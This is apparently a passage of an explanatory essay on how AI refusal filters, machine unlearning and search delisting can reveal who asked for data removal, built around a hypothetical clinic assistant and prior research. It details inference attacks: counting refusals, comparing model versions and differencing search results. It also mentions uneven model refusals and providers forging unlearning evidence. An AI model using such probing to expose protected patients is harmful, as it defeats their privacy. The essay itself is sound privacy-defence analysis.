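The clinic can make the rule less restrictive by limiting it to certain subjects. The assistant could decline questions about diagnoses and medication but still give appointment times and phone numbers. The chance stays at 0.4% as long as every removal concerns a diagnosis or a drug. If one patient also wanted an address removed, the assistant would have to stop giving out all addresses. Permitted answers can also hint at a diagnosis, for example if Rosa Lind's next appointment is with an epilepsy specialist.

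Limiting the rule to certain people works less well. Suppose all 40 removed patients attend one branch of the clinic, and the assistant declines treatment questions about that branch's patients only. An employee who knows why the clinic chose that branch can work out each patient's chance of being one of the 40.

| Patients covered, including all 40 | Others whose information the assistant withholds | Chance that a covered patient is on the list |
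|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 400 | 360 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 960 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 9,960 | 0.4% |

The clinic could avoid this leak by choosing a branch at random, but a branch with 1,000 patients would then cover only about four of the 40.

The category also has to be recognizable from the question alone. The assistant could decline all questions about psychiatric care, whoever the patient was, without identifying anyone, but if it declined all questions about patients who had received that care, its refusals would identify those 500 patients.

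Exceptions can bring the leak back. Suppose the assistant may discuss any patient who signs a consent form, and 9,000 patients sign, none of them on the removal list. A refusal now shows that the neighbour is one of the other 1,000, which raises the chance that the neighbour is on the list from 0.4% to 4%. An exception for doctors would reveal nothing to the rest of the staff, because it depends on who is asking. But the clinic would still have to decide what the assistant tells a doctor about the 40 patients on the list.

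Gaps in the rule are dangerous if the old model is still running behind it. Suppose the rule doesn't recognise "What's in her pill box?" as a treatment question. The employee can discover this by asking about other patients, then ask about the neighbour. If the old model refuses to answer about the neighbour, the employee has the same strong evidence as before. The clinic could blank out names before applying the rule, so that the rule treats everyone alike, but it would still miss some wordings.

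A rule that a model learns in training may also apply unevenly. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused to predict poll results about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents with memory, found refusals for 31.3% of identifying details but 4.8% of preferences. Treating kinds of information differently is harmless if users can predict it, but treating names differently may not be.

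Suppose the clinic trains its rule mostly on examples about the 40 removed patients, and the model ends up declining 99% of treatment questions about them and 90% about everyone else. One refusal is almost no evidence that a patient was removed. But if the replies are independent, 50 refusals in a row are about 117 times as likely for a removed patient as for anyone else, and would raise the chance that someone is a removed patient from 0.4% to 32%. A separate program that applies the rule without seeing the list of removed patients avoids this problem.

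Accidental refusals near a target are no substitute for a uniform rule, since Au and colleagues found their targets despite them.

### The notice under a name search

Search engines have faced a similar leak since May 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask them to remove certain links from searches for their names. The links stay in the index and can appear in other searches. Google first planned to tell users when it had removed something, as it does with pirated content. Regulators objected that this would reveal that some individuals had wanted information suppressed, according to a news report quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Show A Right To Be Forgotten Removal Notice*.

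Google began adding a notice to most name searches: "Some results may have been removed under data protection law in Europe". According to Google's *How are you implementing the recent Court of Justice…*, the notice also appears on pages unaffected by a removal. Someone who searches for an unusual name and sees the notice therefore can't tell whether the person with that name requested a removal.

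In November 2014, Europe's data protection authorities, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, published *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice of the European Union Judgment*. They wrote that showing a notice only where links were missing would "strongly undermine the purpose of the ruling". They would accept a notice only if users could never conclude from it that a specific person had asked for a removal. Because it is difficult to tie notices to particular kinds of search, they recommended a permanent general statement on the search engine's pages.

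A permanent statement is safer because the search engine doesn't have to decide what counts as a name. Google's notice didn't appear for some names because Google was still building its database of names, and celebrities were supposed to be exempt, according to Search Engine Land's *Why Everyone In The EU May Look Like They've Made A…*. These omissions don't reveal a request as long as Google ignores removals when it decides whose name gets the notice.

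But users can't see how Google decides which names to exempt. A search for Max Mosley, who had won court cases against Google over photographs, did bring up the notice. Danny Sullivan, who wrote the Search Engine Land article, suggested that Google might consider Mosley not famous enough or his name too common. A reader who knew only that celebrities were exempt could have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that Mosley had made a request.

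### Finding the people behind delisted links

Even with a perfect notice, comparing the results of different searches can reveal that a link was removed. If Google delists an article for one person, it still returns the article in searches that don't include that person's name. In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) used this difference to identify people who had asked for links to be removed.

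The researchers started with 283 delisted articles from the BBC, the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and the Guardian. These outlets had republished the links after Google notified them of the removals. The articles mentioned an average of 2.1 people each. The researchers searched Google's UK site for each article's title together with each name in it. If the article was missing from the results for one name, they concluded that this person had requested the delisting. They identified 80 people behind the requests for 103 articles. For the other 180, the person who made the request probably wasn't named in the article.

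The researchers then looked for undisclosed removals. They used 37 terms related to crime and investigations to collect 85,123 articles from the Spanish newspaper El Mundo, and narrowed these to 4,164 articles and 6,410 pairs of an article and a name. Searching for each pair revealed two delisted articles and the people who had asked for their removal. Extrapolating from their UK results, the researchers estimated that a larger search could find 30% to 40% of delisted news links across the EU, though Google's limits on automated searches would slow it down.

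The same comparison should still be possible under the policy in Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, because Google removes links only from searches for the person's name. It removes them on all its European sites, and on every Google site for users in that person's country. Users elsewhere can still find the link through a non-European Google site, so an observer could also compare results from two countries.

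Xue and colleagues could see only one defence, which was to hide a delisted article from every search. They thought many people would consider this a strong form of censorship. Even then, anyone who knew the article existed might notice it was missing. A true category rule would have to go much further and hide, for example, all news about criminal charges from all name searches.

Publishers have also exposed people directly. Fortune (2014) reported that The New York Times named two people again in an article about Google's suppression of links to a 2002 story about them. Searches for their names then brought up the new article instead of the old one. But republication doesn't always attract attention. Xue and colleagues had Google search data for 22 of the people they identified, and search interest rose for only 10 of them after news outlets republished the links.

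The European authorities had advised against routinely notifying publishers. Sweden's regulator later objected that a notified site owner could move the page to a new address, where Google would list it again, according to IAPP's *Swedish DPA fines Google in RTBF case*. A Stockholm court then ruled that the notification itself breached the requester's privacy. IAPP's *Google ends publisher notifications of 'right to be forgotten' content removal* (2024) cites a Guardian report that Google had stopped sending the notifications. Google's FAQs describe a smaller change, in which it still notifies site owners where possible but shares no personal data about the requester.

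### Neither confirm nor deny

British public authorities apply a similar rule to requests under freedom of information law. They normally have to say whether they hold the information someone asks for, even if they won't release it. But they can refuse to confirm or deny this if either answer would reveal something protected. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees the law, explains how in *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*.

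In one of its examples, someone asked the Department for Education for information about complaints against Dominic Cummings, a former government adviser. Confirming or denying that it held any would have revealed whether there had been complaints. Since either answer would have disclosed personal information, the department could refuse to give one.

Refusing to confirm or deny holding information works only if an authority gives the same reply when it holds nothing. The Crown Prosecution Service, for instance, neither confirms nor denies holding information about an extradition until the person's arrest. If it said "no" about everyone except the people it was pursuing, anyone who got a different reply would know to flee. The ICO says an authority can give this reply without checking its files, much as a simulatable auditor decides without looking at the data.

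The ICO's guidance also advises authorities to publish a policy and apply it consistently to each type of information, but not to use it for every request. For example, an authority could probably confirm that it had received complaints about banks in the past six months, but might have to avoid saying so about one branch in the past month. Similarly, the clinic could say that some patients had asked for removal without saying whether the neighbour had.

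The reason given for a refusal can also leak information. According to the ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact*, citing section 23 shows that the information relates to a security body, while citing only section 24 shows that it doesn't. If the clinic's assistant explained some refusals with "removed at the patient's request" and others with "treatment question", the rule would no longer hide which information had been removed.

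### CNIL's advice on lists of people

The French data protection regulator, CNIL, applied this reasoning to generative AI in recommendations announced in *AI and GDPR* (2025) and detailed in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026). CNIL considers retraining the most effective way to correct or erase personal data in a model. Where retraining would be disproportionately expensive, it recommends filtering the system's output, provided the developer can show that users can't get round the filter.

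CNIL prefers filters that follow general rules to a "blacklist" of people who have exercised their rights. A general rule would detect personal data in the output, for example with software that recognises names, and replace it with pseudonyms. CNIL says a developer who has to use a blacklist should keep the list secure and assess whether the filter makes membership inference easier. It warns that a filter can change the statistical pattern of the output enough to identify people who objected.

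This is a clear official warning about target leakage, although CNIL doesn't limit how much a filter may leak. CNIL treats filters like OpenAI's blocklist as a fallback. A general rule about private individuals would have been less likely to draw attention to "David Mayer", because ChatGPT would have treated many other names the same way.

The rule applies only to systems that aren't meant to produce personal data, so the clinic can't use it for its assistant. The clinic would have to retrain its model or use a list. CNIL allows developers to handle several requests in one round of retraining and to use filters in the meantime. If the clinic used a list while it waited, the 40 patients would be exposed until the new model was ready.

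General chatbots also need an exception for public figures. In one of CNIL's examples, a language model correctly describes the official roles of public figures, and its developer can in principle reject an erasure request from one of them because retraining would be expensive. But it is often unclear who counts as a public figure. The Article 29 Working Party wrote that nobody can establish with certainty what kind of public role justifies access to information about a person.

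That uncertainty creates another leak. Suppose 1% of a country's mayors have asked to be removed from a chatbot's answers. The chatbot refuses questions about all of them and about 10% of the other mayors, whom it misclassifies as private individuals. A refusal then raises the chance that a mayor asked for removal from 1% to about 9%. A precise exception, such as one for all current elected officials, would prevent this leak only if the developer applied it even to mayors who asked for removal.

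### Withholding lawful information

Critics object that broad refusals keep lawful information from people with good reasons to want it. Xue and colleagues give the example of an article about two people arrested for sexual assault, one of whom is later acquitted and asks for the article to be hidden. Removing it from every search would grant that request but also hide the news about the other person.

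Authorities can also use a broad rule to avoid scrutiny. According to Privacy International (2018), British police forces refused to confirm or deny holding information about IMSI catchers, surveillance devices that collect data from nearby phones, even when the information was legislation or codes of practice. The campaign group successfully challenged the refusals for those documents, but the Information Commissioner's Office let the police keep the same response for contracts and internal guidance. In a case described in Information Rights and Wrongs' *NCND for personal data*, a tribunal rejected the argument that an NHS trust could refuse to confirm or deny holding reviews of its own management, one of which the press had already written about.

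Secrecy about removals makes abuse harder to detect. Techdirt's *Thanks To Swedish Court Ruling, Google No Longer Notifying Publishers* argues that the only real way to prevent bogus delisting requests was for publishers to expose them. Google's study, *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, found that requests were also concentrated, with 1,000 requesters accounting for 16% of them.

The Article 29 Working Party replied that delisting has little effect on access to information, because the original page stays online and people can find it through other searches. That is a reasonable defence of delisting, but Xue and colleagues used such searches to identify people. Publishing statistics and the criteria for removal, as the Working Party recommended, would give the public some oversight without naming anyone.

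British law addresses the objection with a public interest test, which applies to many of the exemptions. The authority has to weigh the public interest in knowing whether it holds the information against the harm of revealing whether it does. The ICO says the authority must not base this decision on what the information contains, partly because its reasoning could then reveal that the information exists. A developer could similarly decide in advance which categories are too important to the public to withhold, without considering who has asked for removal.

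At the clinic, the objection is weaker than it looks from the figure of 9,960, because most of those patients would probably be glad that a curious employee could no longer look up their treatment. Doctors and nurses with a legitimate reason to ask would lose out, since they would have to open the patient's chart instead. If the assistant were their only quick source of information in an emergency, the rule could do far more harm than good.

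## Answering as if the data had never been there

A category-wide rule hides the 40 removed patients but makes the assistant less useful for everyone. The clinic could instead try to make the assistant respond as if it had never trained on those patients' histories. If asked about Rosa Lind, it would reply "no such patient", as it does for any stranger's name, and it would still answer questions about the other 9,960 patients.

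Whether this hides the removal depends on what the employee already knows. Suppose the clinic serves a town of 100,000 people, and the employee has no idea whether Rosa Lind is a patient. The chance that she is one of the 40 is 0.04%. The reply barely changes that chance, because the assistant gives the same reply about 90,000 residents who were never patients. But if the employee knows she is a patient, having seen her in the waiting room, the reply raises the chance from 0.4% to 100%.

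### A standard for the model

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned "as if it had never trained on the data" into a definition. Let $U$ be the model after unlearning and $R$ a model trained without the forget set. Training involves randomness, so each could turn out in many ways. The unlearning method meets the standard, now usually called (ε,δ)-unlearning, if for every set $T$ of possible models

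$$\Pr[U\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in T]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in T]+\delta .$$

This is the formula for differential privacy, applied to a model that has unlearned the data and a model that was never trained on it. In exact unlearning, ε and δ are both zero. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an observer who starts with even odds on whether the data was removed or never there can become at most 52.5% sure of either. The limit applies to the model's weights and therefore to anything it writes. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) proves that such a guarantee limits how well any attacker can tell which samples a model has unlearned, regardless of computing power.

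Unlearning can bring a model's weights close to those of a retrained model and still leave evidence of the deleted data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model with a separate weight for each training record. If a record was never in the data, its weight is exactly zero. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 almost matches the retrained model, but anyone who looks at the weights can see that the record was once there.

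Their own method therefore adds random noise during the original training. To remove a record, it moves the weights in one step to roughly where they would have been without it, and the noise hides the remaining error. In the worst case, this error grows in proportion to the number of removals, so a fixed amount of noise can hide the error from only a limited number before the developer has to retrain.

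Most methods with such a guarantee require a model whose training has a single best solution, and training a large neural network doesn't have one. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) makes a similar point about the assumptions behind two versions of the standard. A few recent methods cover neural networks, but nobody seems to have shown that they work for a large commercial language model.

### A standard for the whole organisation

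Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, proposed a broader standard, deletion compliance, which covers everything an organisation stores and everything it tells outsiders. They compare two worlds. In the real one, Rosa Lind gives the clinic her data and later has the clinic delete it. In the ideal one, she never contacts the clinic. Any test $D$ looks at the clinic's memory and at everything the rest of the world has seen, and outputs 1 or 0. The clinic complies if, for every such test,

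$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{real})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{ideal})=1]\big|$$

is negligibly small.

Under this definition, the clinic is not allowed to remember even that it deleted something. A list of 40 names would break the rule, and so would a filter or a trained refusal built from that list. If the clinic stores files one after another, deleting one can also break the rule, because the gap on the disk shows that a file was there and how big it was. Garg and colleagues suggest a weaker version for some uses, in which an organisation may remember that it deleted data but not what the data were. This version would permit some target leakage.

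The full definition is too strict for the clinic's assistant. Staff read about Rosa Lind before she asked for removal, so they have already seen information they would never have seen in the ideal world. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) point out in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* that a public bulletin board could never comply either, because people post there so that others will read it.

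Cohen and colleagues propose a standard called deletion-as-control. After the deletion, the clinic's records may depend on Rosa Lind's data only through the effects those data have already had on other people. If her sister's history mentions her epilepsy, that history can stay as it is. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, also separate deletion from secrecy. They require that a program could reconstruct the clinic's records from what everyone else has seen, which would show that the clinic kept nothing extra about her. Cohen and colleagues object that this could let an organisation keep anything somebody has already read.

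Neither alternative hides the request. When a post disappears from a bulletin board, everyone who read it can see that it is gone.

### When one standard holds and the other fails

Behavioural indistinguishability means that an outside observer cannot tell whether a question touches the forget set. To test this, the observer has to compare the model's responses about Rosa Lind with its responses about people who were never in the data and about people who are still in it. (ε,δ)-unlearning covers only the comparison with people who were never in the data.

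| What the clinic does | What the employee has | Does the model behave as if retrained? | Can the employee tell that she asked for removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains without the 40 | No idea whether she was a patient | Yes | Hardly |
| Retrains without the 40 | Knowledge that she is a patient | Yes | Yes |
| Retrains without the 40 | Answers saved from the old version | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the old model but declines treatment questions about everyone | Knowledge that she is a patient | No | No |
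| Keeps the old model but refuses questions about the 40 | Knowledge that she is a patient | No | Yes |

The third row is the biggest problem for developers, because even exact unlearning doesn't prevent the leak. The fourth row has the opposite problem, because the clinic's model still holds the histories.

### Leaving data out and retraining in batches

Removing a record before training is cleanest, because no version of the model has then contained it and nobody can compare versions. A known patient's absence is still conspicuous unless the clinic also leaves out patients for other reasons. Suppose it trains the model on a random 80% of its patients, minus anyone who asked for removal. About 2,030 patients are then missing, and an employee who finds that Rosa Lind is one of them can infer only a 2% chance that she asked for removal. The drawback is that the model can't answer questions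 about roughly 2,000 people who never asked to be left out.

For requests that arrive after training, the clinic could retrain on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. A request would then wait six weeks on average, but the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and using a filter in the meantime would expose the list.

Handling removal requests in batches does more to hide when each person asked than who asked. If patients disappear from the assistant only at their own request, comparing two quarterly versions reveals everyone in the batch. If the clinic also drops 500 patients who have moved away, only about 7% of the missing names belong to people who asked for removal. But an observer may know who has moved and can then rule those patients out. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) reports that comparing versions of a model still worked when developers removed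 samples in groups, and when they added some samples while deleting others.

Retraining can also take less computation than starting from scratch. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) describes splitting the training data into parts and training a smaller model on each. A removal then affects only one of the smaller models. If the clinic split its data into 20 parts, one request would mean retraining a twentieth of the system. A batch of 40 requests spread at random would touch about 17 of the 20 parts, so batching would cancel most of the saving.

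### Training so that a removal changes nothing

If a developer trains with differential privacy, no single record has much effect on the model, so the developer can respond to a removal request by deleting the stored record without changing the model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can satisfy deletion-as-control. It also hides the request well, because the model is the same before and after the deletion.

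The protection weakens as requests accumulate. If ε is 0.1 for one patient, the limit for all 40 together is 4. Guo and colleagues add that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy even with a large ε.

This works for a model that learns general patterns, such as which symptoms tend to occur together. But, like adding noise to a database, it doesn't suit the clinic's assistant, which has to give facts about individual patients.

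### Imitating ignorance

A developer can use less computation by keeping the trained model and adjusting it until it answers questions about removed patients as a retrained model would. The developer first has to know how the model answers questions about patients who were never in its training data. One way to find out is to ask it about invented patients.

Training the model to always say "no such patient" may reveal whose records were removed. Suppose the model gives that reply for unknown names 90% of the time and makes up a diagnosis otherwise. If the clinic trains it to give that reply every time for the 40 removed patients, 20 such replies in a row are about eight times as likely for a removed patient as for a stranger. To match a retrained model, the assistant would have to make up diagnoses for real people 10% of the time, which could do harm. It would be better to train the model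 to admit ignorance consistently about strangers too.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tested how well various methods imitate a model that never saw the data. The researchers trained a classifier on a random half of a pool of 4,500 images, along with other images, and then made it unlearn that half. An auditor, given only the unlearned model, its starting weights and the order of the training data, guessed which images from the pool the model had been trained on. From the number of correct guesses, the researchers calculated a lower bound on the true ε with 95% confidence.

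| Unlearning method | Formal guarantee? | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy training steps with clipped weights | Yes | about 0 |
| Further training on retained data only | No | 81.5 |
| Raising the error on the forget set | No | 79.5 |
| A one-step correction with added noise | Only for simpler models | 142.5 |

These values apply to the whole forget set, so they don't give the odds for any one image. The last method has a mathematical guarantee, but the classifier violated its assumptions, and the method got the worst result. A developer who quoted the guarantee without checking the assumptions would have been misled.

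A low value is weaker evidence than a high one. The audit found about 0 for the first method even when its guaranteed ε was 100,000, which is no protection, so it may have missed the leak. Results also depended on the data. On a small language model trained on Shakespeare, raising the error on the forget set gave a value of only 0.17. The audit also compared forgotten items only with unseen ones, not with retained ones.

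### How much random refusal would be enough?

The clinic might hope to keep its selective refusals and hide them among random ones. The definition of differential privacy shows how many it would need. Suppose the assistant refuses questions about a removed patient with probability $p$ and questions about any other patient with probability $r$. It decides once for each patient, so repeating a question doesn't help. The guarantee has to hold for both possible responses:

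$$p\le e^{\varepsilon}r \qquad\text{(refusals)}$$
$$1-r\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p) \qquad\text{(answers)}$$

Rearranging the second line gives

$$r\ge 1-e^{\varepsilon}(1-p).$$

If the assistant refuses for 95% of removed patients and answers for only 5%, it must also rarely answer for everyone else. Otherwise, an answer would be strong evidence that a patient is not on the list. The percentages below are calculated from these two lines, not measured.

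| ε | Largest change in the odds | Other patients refused, full guarantee | Other patients refused, if only refusals must be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 94% | 86% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 86% | 35% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 63% | 13% |

The looser version of differential privacy lowers the figures for the full guarantee by no more than δ, so it changes little. If the clinic wanted to refuse for all 40 removed patients, the full guarantee would require it to refuse for everyone, whatever the value of ε.

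At ε = 1, the clinic would refuse treatment questions about roughly 38 of the 40 removed patients and 8,606 of the others. If it refused such questions about everybody, it would answer none. Here it could answer them for 1,354 of the other patients, but it would also give out the histories of two people who had asked for removal.

The last column is more promising. It drops the protection for answers, on the assumption that nobody minds if the employee learns that a patient did not ask for removal. At ε = 1, the assistant would still answer for about 65% of the other patients. An employee who tried every name could cut the list of suspects from 10,000 to about 3,500, each with a 1.1% chance of being on the removal list. Some clinics might accept that, though a third of all answers is a lot to give up to protect 40 people.

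Later removal requests create a further problem. If the clinic keeps the same random choices, the model switches from answering to refusing only for newly removed patients, and an employee who asked about one of them last month will notice. If the clinic makes new random choices for everyone each month, the limits add up, so an ε of 0.1 a month becomes 1.2 after a year.

Noise can therefore make a refusal weaker evidence that someone is on the secret list, and a clinic can choose how weak. But it can't make refusals reliable for people on the list, rare for everyone else and uninformative to an observer, all at the same time. With a small ε, the result is close to a category-wide rule that sometimes fails to refuse.

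### Measures that help a little

Developers can also limit what an observer can see. Most of these measures are sensible, but few researchers have tested them as defences against someone looking for removed names.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Limit on questions, shared across accounts | No direct test. Published attacks show how many questions a limit would have to prevent. |
| No reason codes or token probabilities | The attack by Au and colleagues found its targets without either. |
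| Same wording for every refusal | No direct test. It would hide the reason for a refusal but not the refusal. |
| Same response time for every reply | An established defence in encryption, apparently untested for unlearned language models. |
| Withdrawing old versions | Attacks generally do worse without the old version, but many still work. |

Limiting the number of questions helps most against someone who doesn't start with a name. At 100 questions a day, the largest search by Au and colleagues would take 25 days from one account, or one day from 25 accounts, so the clinic would have to apply the limit to each person or to the staff as a whole. The limit would not stop an employee who wants to ask about one particular neighbour.

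Withdrawing old versions is worthwhile whenever the clinic runs the model itself. It can switch off the old assistant and delete any copies it doesn't need, but it can't erase answers that staff have saved or remember. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them at all. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* proposes four defences against comparing versions of a model. According to *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024), training with differential privacy reduces the leak from such comparisons but makes the model perform worse.

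### Checking a deletion without exposing anyone

The better a system hides removals, the harder it is for Rosa Lind to check that the clinic removed her data. If she can tell from the assistant's replies that her data was removed, so can an employee who asks the same questions.

She could get round this with a secret trigger. In some proposed checks, people plant unusual text in their own data before the model trains on it, then enter that text after asking for removal to see whether the model still reacts. But a medical history is a poor place for planted text, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that a dishonest provider can cheat such checks.

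An outside auditor could instead check on behalf of all 40 patients. Tang and colleagues proved that, for a certain class of models, an auditor who can detect incomplete unlearning by asking questions also learns something about the people whose data stayed in. They consider a provider that carries out only a fraction $\eta$ of the necessary change to the model. Three numbers describe the audit:

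- $\alpha$ is the chance that a cheating provider passes.
- $\alpha'$ is the chance that an honest provider fails.
- $\beta$ is the auditor's advantage over guessing when deciding whether a particular other person's record is in the retained data.

The theorem states that

$$\beta\;\ge\;\min(\kappa,1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha')-\text{small terms},$$

where

$$\kappa=\frac{|\rho|}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\text{influence of that person's record}}{\text{combined influence of the removed records}} .$$

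Here $\rho$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the person's record and the removed records shift the model's weights along the same line. If the number of questions and the noise in the replies stay fixed, the small terms approach zero as the training data grow.

The proof relies on the fact that a question can only detect a movement of the weights. The auditor looks for questions whose answers change if the provider left some of the removed data's influence in place. A retained patient's record that moves the weights along the same line changes the answers to the same questions.

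Suppose the audit makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time. For a retained patient with $\kappa=0.2$, the advantage is at least 0.18, ignoring the small terms. The auditor could then correctly tell whether the patient's record is in the data at least 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With $\kappa$ of 1 or more, the accuracy would be at least 95%. If the audit revealed nothing about this patient, it would detect cheating no better than guessing.

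The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Training has a single best solution, as in logistic regression but not in a language model.
- The auditor sees the model's probabilities, with some random noise, but not its weights.
- The provider may cheat, while the auditor follows the procedure but is curious.
- The auditor doesn't choose questions with the retained person in mind. Questions that avoid exposing a retained patient do exist, but choosing them requires knowing that the patient is in the data.
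- Both sides know which records the provider is supposed to remove.

Meeting the last assumption would itself compromise privacy, because the clinic would have to give the auditor the 40 names before the audit began.

Tang and colleagues first tested the theorem with logistic regression on artificial data. For most retained records $\kappa$ was close to zero, but for a few it was high, so the people most at risk were mainly those whose records resembled the removed ones. The value was also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of removed records. Auditing a batch of 40 removals would therefore expose a typical retained patient about a sixth as much as auditing a single removal, which is another reason to retrain in batches. The reduction would be somewhat smaller for the most exposed patients.

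They then tried neural networks trained on shopping records and on small images, where the theorem doesn't apply. Asking more questions still made the auditor better at both catching cheats and identifying retained records. The leak was larger when the provider removed items from a single category and the retained item came from that same category. At the clinic, auditing the removal of epilepsy patients' records might mostly expose other epilepsy patients. None of the experiments used a language model, so the trade-off is plausible but unproven for the clinic's assistant.

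### Other ways to check

Tang and colleagues found that adding noise to the replies reduces what the auditor learns about people whose data was retained, but also means the auditor catches fewer cheats. The auditor can undo both effects by asking more questions. Training with differential privacy limits what the auditor can learn but also hides the signs of incomplete unlearning.

An auditor can check a cryptographic proof instead of questioning the model. The provider either runs the unlearning procedure on tamper-resistant hardware or produces a short mathematical proof that it ran the procedure correctly. This reveals much less about the retained patients. But Tang and colleagues cite research in which dishonest providers forged evidence of unlearning, and they warn that some schemes release enough detail about the training for an auditor to reconstruct records. A proof about one model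 also doesn't cover other copies of the data. Garg and colleagues point out that proving deletion is impossible in general, because a dishonest organisation can always keep a secret copy.

A trusted auditor avoids the theorem by removing one of its assumptions. If the clinic lets an auditor bound by confidentiality see its training data, code and logs, the auditor can confirm that the 40 histories are absent without inferring anything from the model's replies. But the patients then have to trust the auditor, and the clinic has to trust one more person with the list.

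The inspector may not need the real list to test the method. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit runs training and unlearning many times on chosen data, so a clinic could use invented patients and expose nobody. Godin and Lamontagne suggest that an organisation publish its code and the program that should reproduce its records, so that an independent auditor can experiment on both. Either test could show that a method leaks, but somebody would still have to check that the clinic used the same method on the real 40.
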